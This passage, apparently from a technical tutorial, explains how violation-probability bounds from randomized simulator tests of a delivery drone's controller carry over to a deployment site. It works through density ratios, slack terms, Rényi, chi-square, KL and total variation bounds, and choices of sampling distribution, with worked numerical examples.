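A per-step ratio of 1.1 means that no gust is more than 10% more frequent at the site than in the simulator. Over 100 steps it compounds to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With ε = 0.001, the transferred bound is vacuous after 73 steps. A drone whose simulator draws 50 gusts per second makes 30,000 draws in a ten-minute flight. Even a per-step ratio of 1.001, which would require knowing the distribution of gusts more precisely than anyone can, compounds to about 10¹³ over that flight.

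The number of independent draws per run is partly a modelling decision. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), a theoretical analysis of the method, has the simulator draw its parameters once at the start of each run. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) draws new ones every one or more simulation steps during training and treats the frequency as a setting to tune. If a gust model draws one value every ten seconds and interpolates between them, the ten-minute flight has 60 draws instead of 30,000, and a ratio of 1.1 per draw gives a ratio of about 300 for the whole flight. Having fewer draws helps only if the real wind follows the same slow model.

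The ratio is infinite if the tests redraw a quantity more often than it changes in reality. For example, a parcel's mass stays constant during every real flight, but if the simulator redraws the mass at every step, a sequence of equal masses has probability zero under P. The ratio is also infinite if the simulator fixes the battery voltage for the whole run while the real voltage drops during the flight, because the tests then never contain a falling voltage.

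Persistence causes the same problem less obviously. Suppose that real gusts are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, fading geometrically over longer gaps, and that the simulator draws them independently. The simulator then needs a much larger variance to cover long spells of strong wind, so in nearly all its runs the wind jumps about more than real wind does. Even with the best single variance for all steps, the ratio per step approaches 10 as runs get longer. For 100 steps, c is above 10⁹⁰.

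### A finite list of simulators

Engineers may also have a list of M simulators, one of which accurately models the real system, and not know which one it is. They can then test by sampling each simulator with probability 1/M. The accurate simulator has probability 1 in deployment, so c = 1/(1/M) = M.

If the choice of simulator fully determines the outcome, running each of the M simulators once is better than random sampling, because it shows exactly which ones fail. The ratio leads to the same conclusion less directly. A single failing simulator makes P(E) at least 1/M, so a bound ε below 1/M proves that none fails, while a bound at or above 1/M gives cε ≥ 1, which is vacuous.

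The factor becomes useful when runs contain noise. If M = 20 and the violation probability averaged over the list is at most 0.001, the violation probability on the real system is at most 0.02. The worst case occurs when the other 19 simulators have a violation probability of zero.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* studies training in the same set-up. It bounds the reward that the trained controller loses compared with the best controller for the real system, and the main bound for a finite list of M simulators grows as M^1.5. If the simulators differ measurably from each other, another bound grows only slowly with the length of the run, but it includes a factor of M³. A controller with memory achieves this by identifying the simulator during the run. These bounds apply to lost reward, so M remains the factor for a violation probability, but they also get worse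 as the list grows. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, attribute this partly to uniform randomization ignoring any data the engineers already have from the real system.

A grid with ten values for each of ten parameters is a list of 10¹⁰ simulators, so c is 10¹⁰, the same as for a site that uses a tenth of each parameter's range. As the grid gets finer, M grows without limit and the list approaches the continuous box.

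### One machine with fixed parameters

Much of the work on domain randomization concerns a single laboratory robot whose mass, friction and delay are fixed but unknown. If the other conditions are also fixed, Q puts all its probability on one point θ*. P has a density over the box, so it gives θ* probability zero and c is infinite.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* describes the usual hypothesis behind domain randomization as requiring the real parameters to lie in the support of the sampling distribution (roughly, inside the sampled ranges). This requirement yields no finite c, because however small the bound ε > 0 on P(E) is, the violation set can still contain θ* and a tiny region around it.

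*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* has the same problem when it moves from a finite list to an infinite class of simulators. It handles this by assuming that performance changes smoothly near θ*. The lost reward is then at most a quantity divided by the probability of sampling from a neighbourhood of θ*, plus a term for how much performance changes within that neighbourhood. In ten dimensions, a neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each range has probability 10⁻¹⁰ under uniform sampling, so dividing by it multiplies the quantity by 10¹⁰. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) concludes that the designer must choose the sampling distribution with strong prior knowledge of the real system, because uniform randomization has an exponentially small chance of drawing a model close to the real one.

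Whether c is finite therefore depends on what Q stands for, and the same phrase, "the violation probability in deployment", can have three meanings.

Q may describe a fleet of drones, giving the frequency of each condition over all flights. The bound cε then limits the share of all flights that violate the requirement, which is what a manufacturer or an insurer wants to know. The bound can be small even if violations are frequent for some customers. Suppose that 50 sites have equally many flights, that each site is uniform over half the range in all ten parameters, and that no two sites overlap. For a single site, c is 1,024, so the bound at ε = 0.001 exceeds 1 and is vacuous. For the pooled fleet, the density is 1,024/50, so c is about 20.5 and the bound is about 0.0205. Every flight at one of the 50 sites could violate the requirement without exceeding this bound.

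Q may describe a single unit, in which case some or all parameters are constants. If θ* determines the outcome, the violation probability is either 0 or 1, and randomized tests cannot determine which without a further assumption. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulators to real robots, constructs a decision problem in which averaging misleads. Even when the simulators are arbitrarily close to the real environment, the optimal randomized policy for any training distribution takes an action that exceeds the safety budget in the real environment. The paper attributes this partly to averaging the cost over simulators and partly to the remaining mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, which no density ratio corrects.

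Q may also describe what the engineers believe about one unit, for instance that this drone's drag coefficient is about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This belief has a density, so c can be finite, and cε bounds the probability they should assign to the unit violating the requirement. But the bound depends on what they know, and with P fixed it gets looser as they learn more. If ten independent Gaussian beliefs each have L = 10σ, c is about 10⁶. Four times as many independent measurements would typically halve each σ and raise c to about 10⁹.

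Fickinger and colleagues prove a limiting case of this. They fit a Gaussian distribution over simulator parameters to data from one real system by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and covariance that make the recorded transitions most probable. If the data suffice to identify the parameters, and under some regularity conditions, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameter vector with zero covariance. This convergence helps training, but it sends c to infinity for a bound carried over from a broad P. The measurements have not made the drone less safe. The old tests contain fewer and fewer runs near the parameter values that the engineers now consider plausible, and the remedy is to run new tests near those values.

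### What remains true for one unit when runs are noisy

A weaker statement still holds for a single machine if each run also has its own noise, such as gusts or sensor errors. As before, v(θ) is the violation probability given θ, but θ now contains only the fixed parameters. Each randomized test uses a new θ and new noise, so the tests bound the average of v over P by ε.

By Markov's inequality, for any k > 1, at most a P-fraction 1/k of parameter values θ has a conditional violation probability v(θ) above kε. To see this, let f be the P-fraction of values with v(θ) > kε. These values contribute at least f·kε to the average, which is at most ε, so f ≤ 1/k.

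For the drone with ε = 0.001, at most 10% of the tested parameter values can have a violation probability above 1%, and at most 1% can have one above 10%. The average alone gives no tighter bound, because v could equal kε on a fraction 1/k of the values and 0 on the rest.

The fraction refers to parameter values drawn from P. If a factory's production spread follows P, then 1/k also bounds the chance that a newly built drone has bad parameter values. For an existing drone with no known relation to P, the inequality shows only that bad values are rare under P and doesn't rule them out for this drone.

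Some parameters are fixed for a unit while others change from flight to flight. For the delivery drone, motor strength, drag and sensor delay are roughly fixed for each unit, and the other seven parameters depend on the parcel, the battery charge and the weather. The engineers can apply the density ratio to the changing parameters and Markov's inequality to the fixed ones. Let c_var be the ratio for the changing parameters alone. Suppose that their distribution at the site is the same for every unit and that the tests drew them independently of the fixed ones. Then the average of v over the fixed parameters, under the site's weather and loads, is at most c_var·ε. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 1/k of the fixed values, measured under P, has a violation probability at the site above k·c_var·ε. If the site uses half the range in five of the seven changing parameters, c_var is 32.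 With ε = 0.001 and k = 10, at most a tenth of the fixed values has a violation probability above 0.32. This bound is weak, but without the split c would be infinite.

Schnitzer and colleagues avoid the factor k by separating the two sources of randomness. They draw parameter values from P, conservatively estimate the controller's performance for each value, and apply the scenario theorem to the parameter values only. This directly bounds the share of parameter values for which the controller misses a stated performance level, and they prove that the bound remains valid when the estimates are conservative. Their method requires enough runs or analysis to estimate performance at each sampled value, whereas Markov's inequality works with a single run per value. Both approaches bound a share of P, so neither certifies a particular machine.

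### Which parameters dominate

Because ln c is a sum over independent parameters, an engineer can rank them by how much each contributes. For a parameter that the tests sample uniformly, the contribution is

(number of independent draws per run) × ln(tested width / effective width at the site),

where the effective width is 1 divided by the peak density: the full width for uniform conditions and 2.51σ for Gaussian ones. The table applies this to an invented site for the drone, with independent parameters that each run draws once.

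| Parameter | Conditions at the site | c_j | ln c_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor delay | uniform over a fiftieth of the range | 50 | 3.91 |
| Air density | uniform over a twentieth | 20 | 3.00 |
| Motor strength | Gaussian, σ a tenth of the range | 3.99 | 1.38 |
| Wind speed | uniform over a third | 3 | 1.10 |
| Payload mass | uniform over half | 2 | 0.69 |
| Drag | uniform over half | 2 | 0.69 |
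| Gustiness | uniform over half | 2 | 0.69 |
| Battery voltage | density 6x(1−x) over the full range | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Payload offset, wind direction | same as in the tests | 1 each | 0 |
| All ten | | about 144,000 | 11.9 |

With ε = 0.001, the transferred bound stays below 1 only while ln c is below ln(1,000) = 6.9, which is about ten halvings of range. Sensor delay and air density alone are enough to reach this limit. Without them, c would be about 144 and the bound about 0.14. These two quantities vary least at the site, so the parameters an engineer is least inclined to worry about can loosen the bound the most.

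The parameters to check first are those that are constant at the site, because they make c infinite. The next are those that the simulator redraws many times per run. A gust with a per-step ratio of 1.1 adds 9.5 to ln c over 100 steps, more than sensor delay and air density together. The remaining parameters are ranked by effective width relative to tested range, smallest first. Strongly correlated parameters are ranked as one group by their joint ratio, because their separate contributions can understate it. If the engineers can prove that a parameter has no influence on the safety requirement, they may leave it out of the sum, since only the distribution of the other parameters then matters for the violation set.

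## Handling a ratio that is infinite or large only in a small region

When a Gaussian parameter can leave its tested range, c is infinite, however rarely this happens. With a tested range of ±5σ, it happens in only six flights in ten million. The bound cε is then useless, even though the tests covered nearly all flights well. Adding a term to the bound fixes this.

### Slack

For any number c and any violation set E,

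Q(E) ≤ cP(E) + η, where η = ∫ max(q(θ) − c·p(θ), 0) dθ.

Here the engineers choose c, which no longer has to be the largest value of q/p, and the slack η accounts for the conditions where q/p exceeds c. The difference Q(E) − cP(E) is the integral of q − cp over E, which is largest when E contains exactly the conditions where q exceeds cp. That largest value is η, so Q(E) ≤ cP(E) + η for every E. A controller that fails under exactly those conditions attains equality, so no smaller slack is valid for every controller.

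Information theorists call η the hockey-stick divergence, as in the title of *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026), because the graph of max(r − c, 0) against r is flat up to c and then rises, like a hockey stick. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, treat it as a generalization of the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The slack equals that distance at c = 1 and falls, as c grows, towards the share of deployment conditions that the tests could never have produced.

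*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives a formula that uses only the distribution of the ratio in deployment:

η = c · ∫ Q(q/p > t) / t² dt, integrated from t = c to infinity.

The probability inside the integral is largest at t = c, so η is at most Q(q/p > c). An engineer can therefore use the share of deployment conditions with a ratio above c as a safe, slightly pessimistic slack.

The same step works for an average violation probability v(θ), because v is never above 1. For a quantity without an upper limit, such as a squared error, rare conditions could add any amount to the average. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) add an error term of this kind to a ratio bound on prediction error and note that the resulting bound covers ratios that are unbounded or even infinite.

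### What slack costs

The deployment target τ can never be below η, because η depends only on P, Q and c. More clean test runs can reduce ε but not η. If η is below τ, the tests must establish ε = (τ − η)/c.

Suppose ten parameters are independent and Gaussian at the site, and the tests sample each one uniformly within 4σ of its mean. Each parameter falls outside its range with probability 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, so at least one of the ten does in a fraction η ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. Inside the range, c is about 1.1 × 10⁵. If the target is τ = 0.001, the slack η uses up almost two thirds of it. Dividing the remainder by c gives ε ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, which requires about 4.1 billion clean runs at β = 10⁻⁶. At one second per run, that takes a thousand processors about seven weeks.

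A wider range lowers η and raises c. The table shows both effects for τ = 0.001.

| Tested range | η | c inside the range | ε needed | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3σ | 0.027 | 6,200 | unattainable | |
| ±3.5σ | 0.0046 | 28,800 | unattainable | |
| ±4σ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 billion |
| ±4.15σ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 billion |
| ±4.5σ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 billion |
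| ±5σ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 billion |
| ±6σ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 87 billion |

A range of about ±4.15σ requires the least testing, and the slack is then a third of the target. Choosing too narrow a range is worse than choosing too wide a one, because the target can't be met at ±3.5σ, while at ±5σ the campaign requires about four times the minimum testing. The operator also has to know the site's mean and σ well enough to trust η. If the true σ is larger than assumed, the share of flights outside the range can be many times larger than expected.

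When the simulator redraws a quantity during a flight, η grows quickly with the number of draws, because a single draw outside the range puts the whole flight outside it. With Gaussian gusts and a range of ±4σ, η ≈ 0.0038 for a flight with 60 independent gusts and η ≈ 0.85 for one with 30,000.

### Slack for ratios that compound over time

Slack can also replace a finite but very large ratio. In an earlier example, a per-step ratio of 1.1 compounded to about 13,800 over 100 gusts. Suppose the site produces half of the possible gusts 10% more often than the simulator and the other half 10% less often. The ratio for a flight reaches 13,800 only if all 100 gusts come from the more frequent half, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ at the site. A typical flight has about 55 gusts from that half, so its ratio is 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1.65.

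With c = 50, the ratio exceeds c only on flights with 72 or more gusts from the frequent half, and η is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 0.001, the bound falls from 13.8, which is vacuous, to about 0.05. The bound improves because, over many independent draws, the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its mean, while its maximum grows with every draw.

### What the slack may contain

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) discusses an inequality of the same form. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person. It limits the factor by which the probability of any output can change when one person's record changes, and its relaxed version also allows an additive term. Mironov points out that the same factor and additive term can describe two very different failures. Privacy may weaken gradually, with slightly larger factors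 at slightly smaller probabilities, or it may fail completely in a small share of cases.

The same ambiguity exists for a controller. A slack of 0.0005 may consist of conditions where the ratio is 2c, which the tests still sampled at half the density that c requires, or of conditions that no test run could contain. An operator with 100,000 flights a year and η = 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ from the second source should expect about 63 flights a year under untested conditions. If even one violation a year is unacceptable, η must be small compared with one divided by the number of flights a year. Privacy researchers usually choose an additive term far below one divided by the number of people in the database for a similar reason.

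The inequality assumes that all of these flights violate the requirement, but real controllers often degrade more slowly. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates when a robot policy should abstain from acting, so that at most 5% of its executed actions violate a constraint. The bound held under the shifts that stayed within the task suite. It failed when σ, one parameter of the conditions, left the calibrated range, with median violation rates of 5.4% at σ = 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. These rates are far below 100%, but the density ratio alone cannot justify assuming a rate below 100%, because it contains no information about how violations vary between conditions. The paper recommends calibrating on a slightly wider range than the robot will meet, which increases c but reduces η.

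### The exact worst case

If the engineers know both densities, they can compute the largest Q(E) compatible with P(E) ≤ ε. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, identifies the worst violation set. To construct it, the engineers sort all conditions by q/p and add them from the highest ratio downward until the set's probability under P reaches ε.

To prove this, let t be the ratio at which the filling stops, and compare the resulting set E with any other set E′ that satisfies P(E′) ≤ ε. Conditions in E but not in E′ have q ≥ tp, and conditions in E′ but not in E have q ≤ tp. Therefore Q(E) − Q(E′) ≥ t·(P(E) − P(E′)) ≥ 0.

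Plotting the worst Q(E) against ε gives a curve that flattens as ε grows. At ε = 0, its height is the share of deployment conditions that the tests could never produce. Its slope at each point is the ratio at which the filling stops, so the slope at zero is the largest ratio inside the tested range, the c of the earlier sections. Each choice of c, with its slack η, gives a line cε + η that touches the curve and otherwise lies above it, so choosing the best c for a given ε gives the exact worst case.

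With ten Gaussian parameters again, but tests uniform over a range of 10σ centred on the mean, the largest ratio inside the range is about 1.02 million. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the simple bound is therefore 1.02, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The worst violation set consists of the conditions outside the range, which add almost nothing to the probability here, and a ball around the mean with a radius of 2.29σ, which fills one millionth of the box. The ball's probability at the site is the probability that a chi-square variable with ten degrees of freedom is below 5.23, which is about 12%, so in the exact worst case roughly one flight in eight is a violation.

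The two numbers differ because the ratio peaks at the mean, and conditions close to the mean in all ten parameters are rare. Typical conditions lie about 3σ from the mean, where the ratio is about a hundredth of its peak. Smaller violation sets fit closer to the peak, so the exact curve's advantage shrinks as ε falls. For tests within ±4σ and τ = 0.001, the exact curve requires ε ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ from the ratio and slack in the table above, so it needs about 40% fewer runs.

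The curve is also useful when the ratio has no maximum. For two Gaussian distributions of wind speed with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart, c is infinite. Suppose the site is the windier of the two. At ε = 0.001, the worst set contains all wind speeds more than 3.09σ above the sampling mean. These speeds are only 2.09σ above the site's mean, so Q(E) is about 0.018, or 18 times ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶, Q(E) is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 87 times ε. The multiplier keeps growing as ε falls, but it is finite for any given ε. Mironov notes that Gaussian noise has the same property in privacy: it meets no pure ratio bound but satisfies a range of factor-and-slack pairs, and reporting only one of them leaves out information.

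When no closed form exists, the engineers can compute the curve by simulation without flying the drone, even in simulation:

1. Draw n conditions from Q and compute r = q/p for each.
2. Sort them by r, highest first.
3. Go down the list, adding 1/(n·r) for each condition, until the sum reaches ε.
4. The share of draws counted so far estimates the worst Q(E).

This works because the average of 1/r over draws from Q, counting draws outside E as zero, equals the probability under P of the part of E that can occur in deployment. Ten thousand draws are enough for a value near 12%. A value near 0.1% needs perhaps a million, which still takes little compute because each draw requires only two density evaluations.

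The computation requires the whole function q, and an error in q near the peak directly changes the answer. Since an operator who knows q can often run new tests under it, the curve is mainly useful for judging a completed campaign that is too expensive to repeat.

### Bounds from averages of the ratio

Sometimes the engineers know neither a maximum ratio nor the whole density q, but they can limit some average of the ratio. Many measures of the difference between distributions are based on such averages, including a large family called the φ-divergences. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of decision-making under uncertain distributions, credits Hu and colleagues and Jiang and Guan with a general result for this family. Requiring a violation probability of at most τ for every Q within a given distance of P is equivalent to requiring a violation probability of at most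 some smaller level under P alone. How fast that level shrinks with τ depends on the measure.

**Rényi divergence.** For an order α > 1, Hölder's inequality gives

Q(E) = ∫_E (q/p)·p dθ ≤ [∫ (q/p)^α · p dθ]^(1/α) · P(E)^((α−1)/α).

The Rényi divergence D_α is the logarithm of the integral in brackets, divided by α − 1. Substituting it gives

Q(E) ≤ (e^(D_α) · P(E))^((α−1)/α).

Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, prove this inequality for a problem in communication theory, and Mironov uses it to bound the probability of a bad outcome for a person in a database. At infinite order, the exponent is 1 and the inequality becomes Q(E) ≤ cP(E). At any finite order, the bound goes to zero as ε does, but more slowly. At order 2, the bound is proportional to the square root of ε, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10.

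The engineers may use whichever order gives the smallest bound, since the inequality holds for all orders at once. For one Gaussian parameter in a uniform range, the average of (q/p)^α is c_j^(α−1)/√α if one ignores the small part outside the range. Multiplying over ten parameters gives

Q(E) ≤ (cε)^((α−1)/α) · α^(−5/α) + η,

where c is the largest ratio inside the range and η covers the conditions outside it. The next table uses the range of 10σ, for which η is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶.

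| ε | Ratio: cε + η | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, best order | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.0057 | 0.00065 | 0.00060 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.0049 | 0.0043 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 (vacuous) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁵ | vacuous | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻³ | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | 0.98 |

The best order is about 2.7 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 11 at ε = 10⁻⁹. High orders give more weight to the peak of the ratio, and only the peak matters for very small violation sets. With the right order, the Rényi bound is close to the exact value for small ε. But in the last row, even exact knowledge of Q leaves nearly any violation probability possible. None of these methods gives useful assurance for this site from the drone's original campaign, which had ε = 0.001.

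**Chi-square divergence.** This is the average of (q/p − 1)² under P, written χ², and 1 + χ² equals e^(D₂). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a slightly sharper bound than order 2 alone. For ε small enough that the right side is still increasing in ε,

Q(E) ≤ ε + √(χ² · ε · (1−ε)).

It has the same square-root behaviour. When τ is small compared with χ², the tests must establish a level of about τ²/χ², so a target ten times stricter takes a hundred times as many runs. Simchowitz and colleagues get the same square root for bounded prediction errors. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, gives a closed formula for the exact level at a given χ², and solving the inequality above for ε reproduces it.

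Chi-square (χ²) can be finite when c is infinite. For Gaussians, c is infinite whenever the deployment variance exceeds the sampling variance, but χ² stays finite as long as the deployment variance is less than twice the sampling variance. If the wind at the site has the same mean as in the tests but a 20% larger standard deviation, c is infinite and χ² is only about 0.114. At ε = 0.001, the chi-square bound is about 0.012, and the exact worst case is 0.006.

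**Kullback–Leibler divergence.** This is the average of ln(q/p) under Q, written D. Reducing each condition to "violation" or "no violation" cannot increase it, so

Q(E)·ln(Q(E)/P(E)) + (1−Q(E))·ln((1−Q(E))/(1−P(E))) ≤ D.

This implies the simpler bound Q(E) ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/ε), which shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of digits in 1/ε. For the ten Gaussian parameters with a range of 10σ, D is about 8.8 inside the range. The bound is 0.69 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.46 at ε = 10⁻⁹. Even with the exact form of the inequality, ε must be below 10⁻³⁸⁰⁰ to meet τ = 0.001. A small region with a huge ratio barely changes an average of logarithms, and in the worst case that region contains all the violations. The divergence is better suited to measuring the loss of efficiency from reweighting samples.

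**Total variation.** With c = 1, the slack inequality becomes Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves such a result for an algorithm that stops a search early. If the distribution of new problems is within total variation distance ρ of the old one, the permitted failure probability grows by ρ. The bound is never below TV, however small ε is. When Q is uniform over a part of the box, TV is 1 − 1/c. A site that covers half the range in each of five parameters has c = 32 and TV ≈ 0.97, so at ε = 0.001 the ratio bound is 0.032 and the total variation bound is about 0.97.

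Total variation works well in the opposite situation, where deployment matches the tests except for a few unusual flights. If one flight in 10,000 meets conditions the tests could not include and the rest follow P, then c is infinite, TV is 10⁻⁴, and the bound at ε = 0.001 is 0.0011.

### A comparison over 25 normal distributions

Heinlein and colleagues compared five distance measures on one set of possible deployment conditions, 25 normal distributions of a single quantity with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they searched for the normal sampling distribution whose largest distance to any of the 25 was smallest. They then calculated how low a violation probability the tests would have to establish under that distribution to guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.01 in deployment.

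| Measure | Standard deviation in sampling | Distance that covers all 25 | Level needed for a target of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-square | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total variation | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0 |

Using the ratio about doubles the number of clean runs needed, while using chi-square multiplies it by more than thirty. A level of zero means that no finite campaign is enough. The level is exactly zero for total variation and for the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, because a distribution within those distances can put more than 1% of its probability where the sampling distribution has none. For Kullback–Leibler, the level only rounds to zero. Wei's formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is just as useless in practice.

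The ratio allows the highest level of the five measures for targets below about 0.4, but the lowest for large targets. The ratio divides the target by 2.05, while total variation subtracts 0.24, so total variation overtakes the ratio at a target of about 0.47. For a target of 0.8, the ratio allows a level of 0.39 and total variation allows 0.56. Safety requirements are far below these large targets.

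Two features of the comparison favour the ratio. First, the shift is mild, with one quantity and c = 2.05. In the ten-parameter example, where c is about a million, chi-square gives the smaller bound whenever the bound is above about 3%, though the ratio still does better at τ = 0.001. Second, each level protects against every distribution within the stated distance, including very strange ones, not only the 25 normal distributions. The level for total variation is zero because that distance allows distributions that put up to 24% of their probability where the sampling distribution has none. None of the 25 does this, so an engineer who could rely on the normal shape would use the exact curve and get a positive level.

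### Which bound to use

The choice depends mostly on what the engineers can defend about Q. If they can defend only an upper limit on q/p, cε is the best possible bound. If the limit fails only for conditions whose frequency they can bound, the natural choice is to add slack. That frequency should be well below τ, because the slack reduces how much of τ is left for violations inside the tested range.

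When the engineers have a trusted model of both densities, the exact curve is never worse than the other bounds and takes little extra work. A Rényi bound is useful when a model gives the divergence but not the full distribution of the ratio. This can happen with long sequences of independent disturbances, because the divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences of its steps. The engineers should then compare several orders. Chi-square alone suits moderate targets and cases where the ratio has no finite maximum. Total variation is suitable only when P and Q are nearly the same, and Kullback–Leibler is too weak for a strict target unless D is tiny.

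If deployment parameters are Gaussian but the tests cover only a finite range, every divergence above except total variation is infinite. Engineers can then combine the methods by counting the conditions outside the range in the slack and applying a Rényi bound to the rest, as in the ten-parameter table.

None of this helps at a site where conditions are uniform over a small part of the box, because the ratio is constant on that part. The exact curve is the straight line cε up to 1, and every Rényi order gives a bound at least as large. Lowering the factor from c to c′ requires a slack of 1 − c′/c, so halving c = 1,024 requires a slack of 1/2, or half of all flights. A smaller bound at such a site requires either different test conditions or an assumption about where the controller fails.

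## Choosing or reweighting the samples to lower the cost

Choosing different test conditions lowers c only if the engineers know something about where the drone will fly. The reduction depends on how much they know and whether they learn it before or after the tests.

### The best sampling distribution for several possible sites

Suppose the drone may go to any one of several sites, and site s has density q_s. For each θ, let q_max(θ) be the largest of the values q_s(θ). If one sampling density p has a ratio of at most c for every site, then q_s(θ) ≤ c·p(θ) for every s, and therefore q_max(θ) ≤ c·p(θ). Since p integrates to 1, integrating both sides gives

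c ≥ c_min, where c_min = ∫ q_max(θ) dθ.

The density p = q_max/c_min reaches the value c_min, because every q_s is at most q_max = c_min·p. So c_min is the smallest bound on the ratio q_s/p that holds for all the sites at once, and the engineers obtain it by sampling in proportion to q_max.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a control policy by trial and error, has the same problem, because each candidate policy leads to its own distribution of situations and one data set has to cover them all. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves, for countable sets, that the smallest ratio equals the area under the upper outline of all the candidate densities, with overlaps counted once. It calls this ratio the coverability coefficient. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that no sampling distribution can have a ratio below this coefficient.

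Sampling from q_max/c_min is easy when the list has K sites. A program picks a site at random, draws conditions θ from that site's density, and keeps them with probability q_max(θ) divided by the sum of all the q_s(θ). It simulates a flight only for the conditions it keeps.

The maximum of K densities is never above their sum, so c_min is at most K, and it equals K when the sites do not overlap. In the earlier fleet example, the 50 sites do not overlap, and each is uniform over half the range in all ten parameters. Broad uniform tests have c = 1,024 for each site, while tests that cover only the 50 sites have c = 50. This reduces the number of clean runs needed to meet τ = 0.001 from 14 million to about 691,000. Overlap between sites lowers c_min below K. For two sites, c_min is 1 plus the total variation distance between them, so it is only 1.38 for two Gaussian wind distributions with equal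 spread and means one standard deviation apart.

If the engineers know only the size of the site's sub-box, the result is much less favourable. Let the site be uniform over a sub-box that spans a fraction r of each range and may lie anywhere in the box. Every θ lies in some such sub-box, where the density is r⁻ᵐ, so q_max equals r⁻ᵐ everywhere and

c_min = r⁻ᵐ.

The case r = 1/2 can be proved without integrals. The box splits into 1,024 sub-boxes of that size, and any P must give at least one of them a probability of 1/1,024 or less. Uniform sampling over the whole box reaches this limit exactly, so it is the best choice for an engineer who knows nothing about the sub-box's location, but its ratio is still 1,024. If the sub-box can be arbitrarily small, no sampling distribution has a finite ratio.

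Even rough knowledge of the sub-box's location greatly reduces c_min. Suppose that each of the ten parameters stays within an interval one tenth as long as its tested range, and that the engineers know the interval's centre to within 1% of the range either way. The possible sub-boxes then fill a box whose sides are 0.12 of the tested range, so c_min is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. It rises to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if the centre is known to within 5% either way, and to 10¹⁰ if the location is unknown.

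For a Gaussian parameter with a known σ and a mean known to lie in an interval of width σ, the best sampling density is flat over that interval and falls off as half a Gaussian on each side. It gives c_min ≈ 1.40 for one parameter and about 29 for ten. The best Gaussian sampling distribution for the same sites has a standard deviation of about 1.28σ and gives 1.56 for one parameter and 84 for ten.

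Some parameters do not depend on the site. In the invented site with c ≈ 144,000, sensor delay contributed a factor of 50 to c. If the delay comes from the hardware and has the same distribution everywhere, the engineers can draw it from that distribution and reduce c to about 2,900 while sampling the other nine parameters as broadly as before.

### Mixing narrow and broad tests

A list of candidate sites may leave out the real one. Engineers can guard against this by drawing each condition from a narrow density p₁ with probability w and from a broad density p₂ otherwise. The combined density is p = w·p₁ + (1−w)·p₂, which is at least w·p₁ everywhere. If q ≤ c₁p₁, then

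q ≤ c₁p₁ ≤ (c₁/w)·p,

so the mixture has a ratio of at most c₁/w. The same argument applies to p₂ with its weight 1−w. Mixtures of this kind are familiar in simulation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, credit Hesterberg with suggesting one whose first component concentrates near the peak of the quantity of interest.

For the drone, suppose the engineers expect a site where each of the ten parameters is uniformly distributed over half its range. The table shows the ratio for this site and for a site of the same size that does not overlap with it.

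| Share of narrow runs | c at the expected site | c at a site elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10,240 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

If half of the runs are narrow, about 27,600 clean runs are enough to meet τ = 0.001 at the expected site, while broad runs alone would take 14 million. If the forecast is wrong, the engineers need only twice as many runs as they would with broad tests alone.

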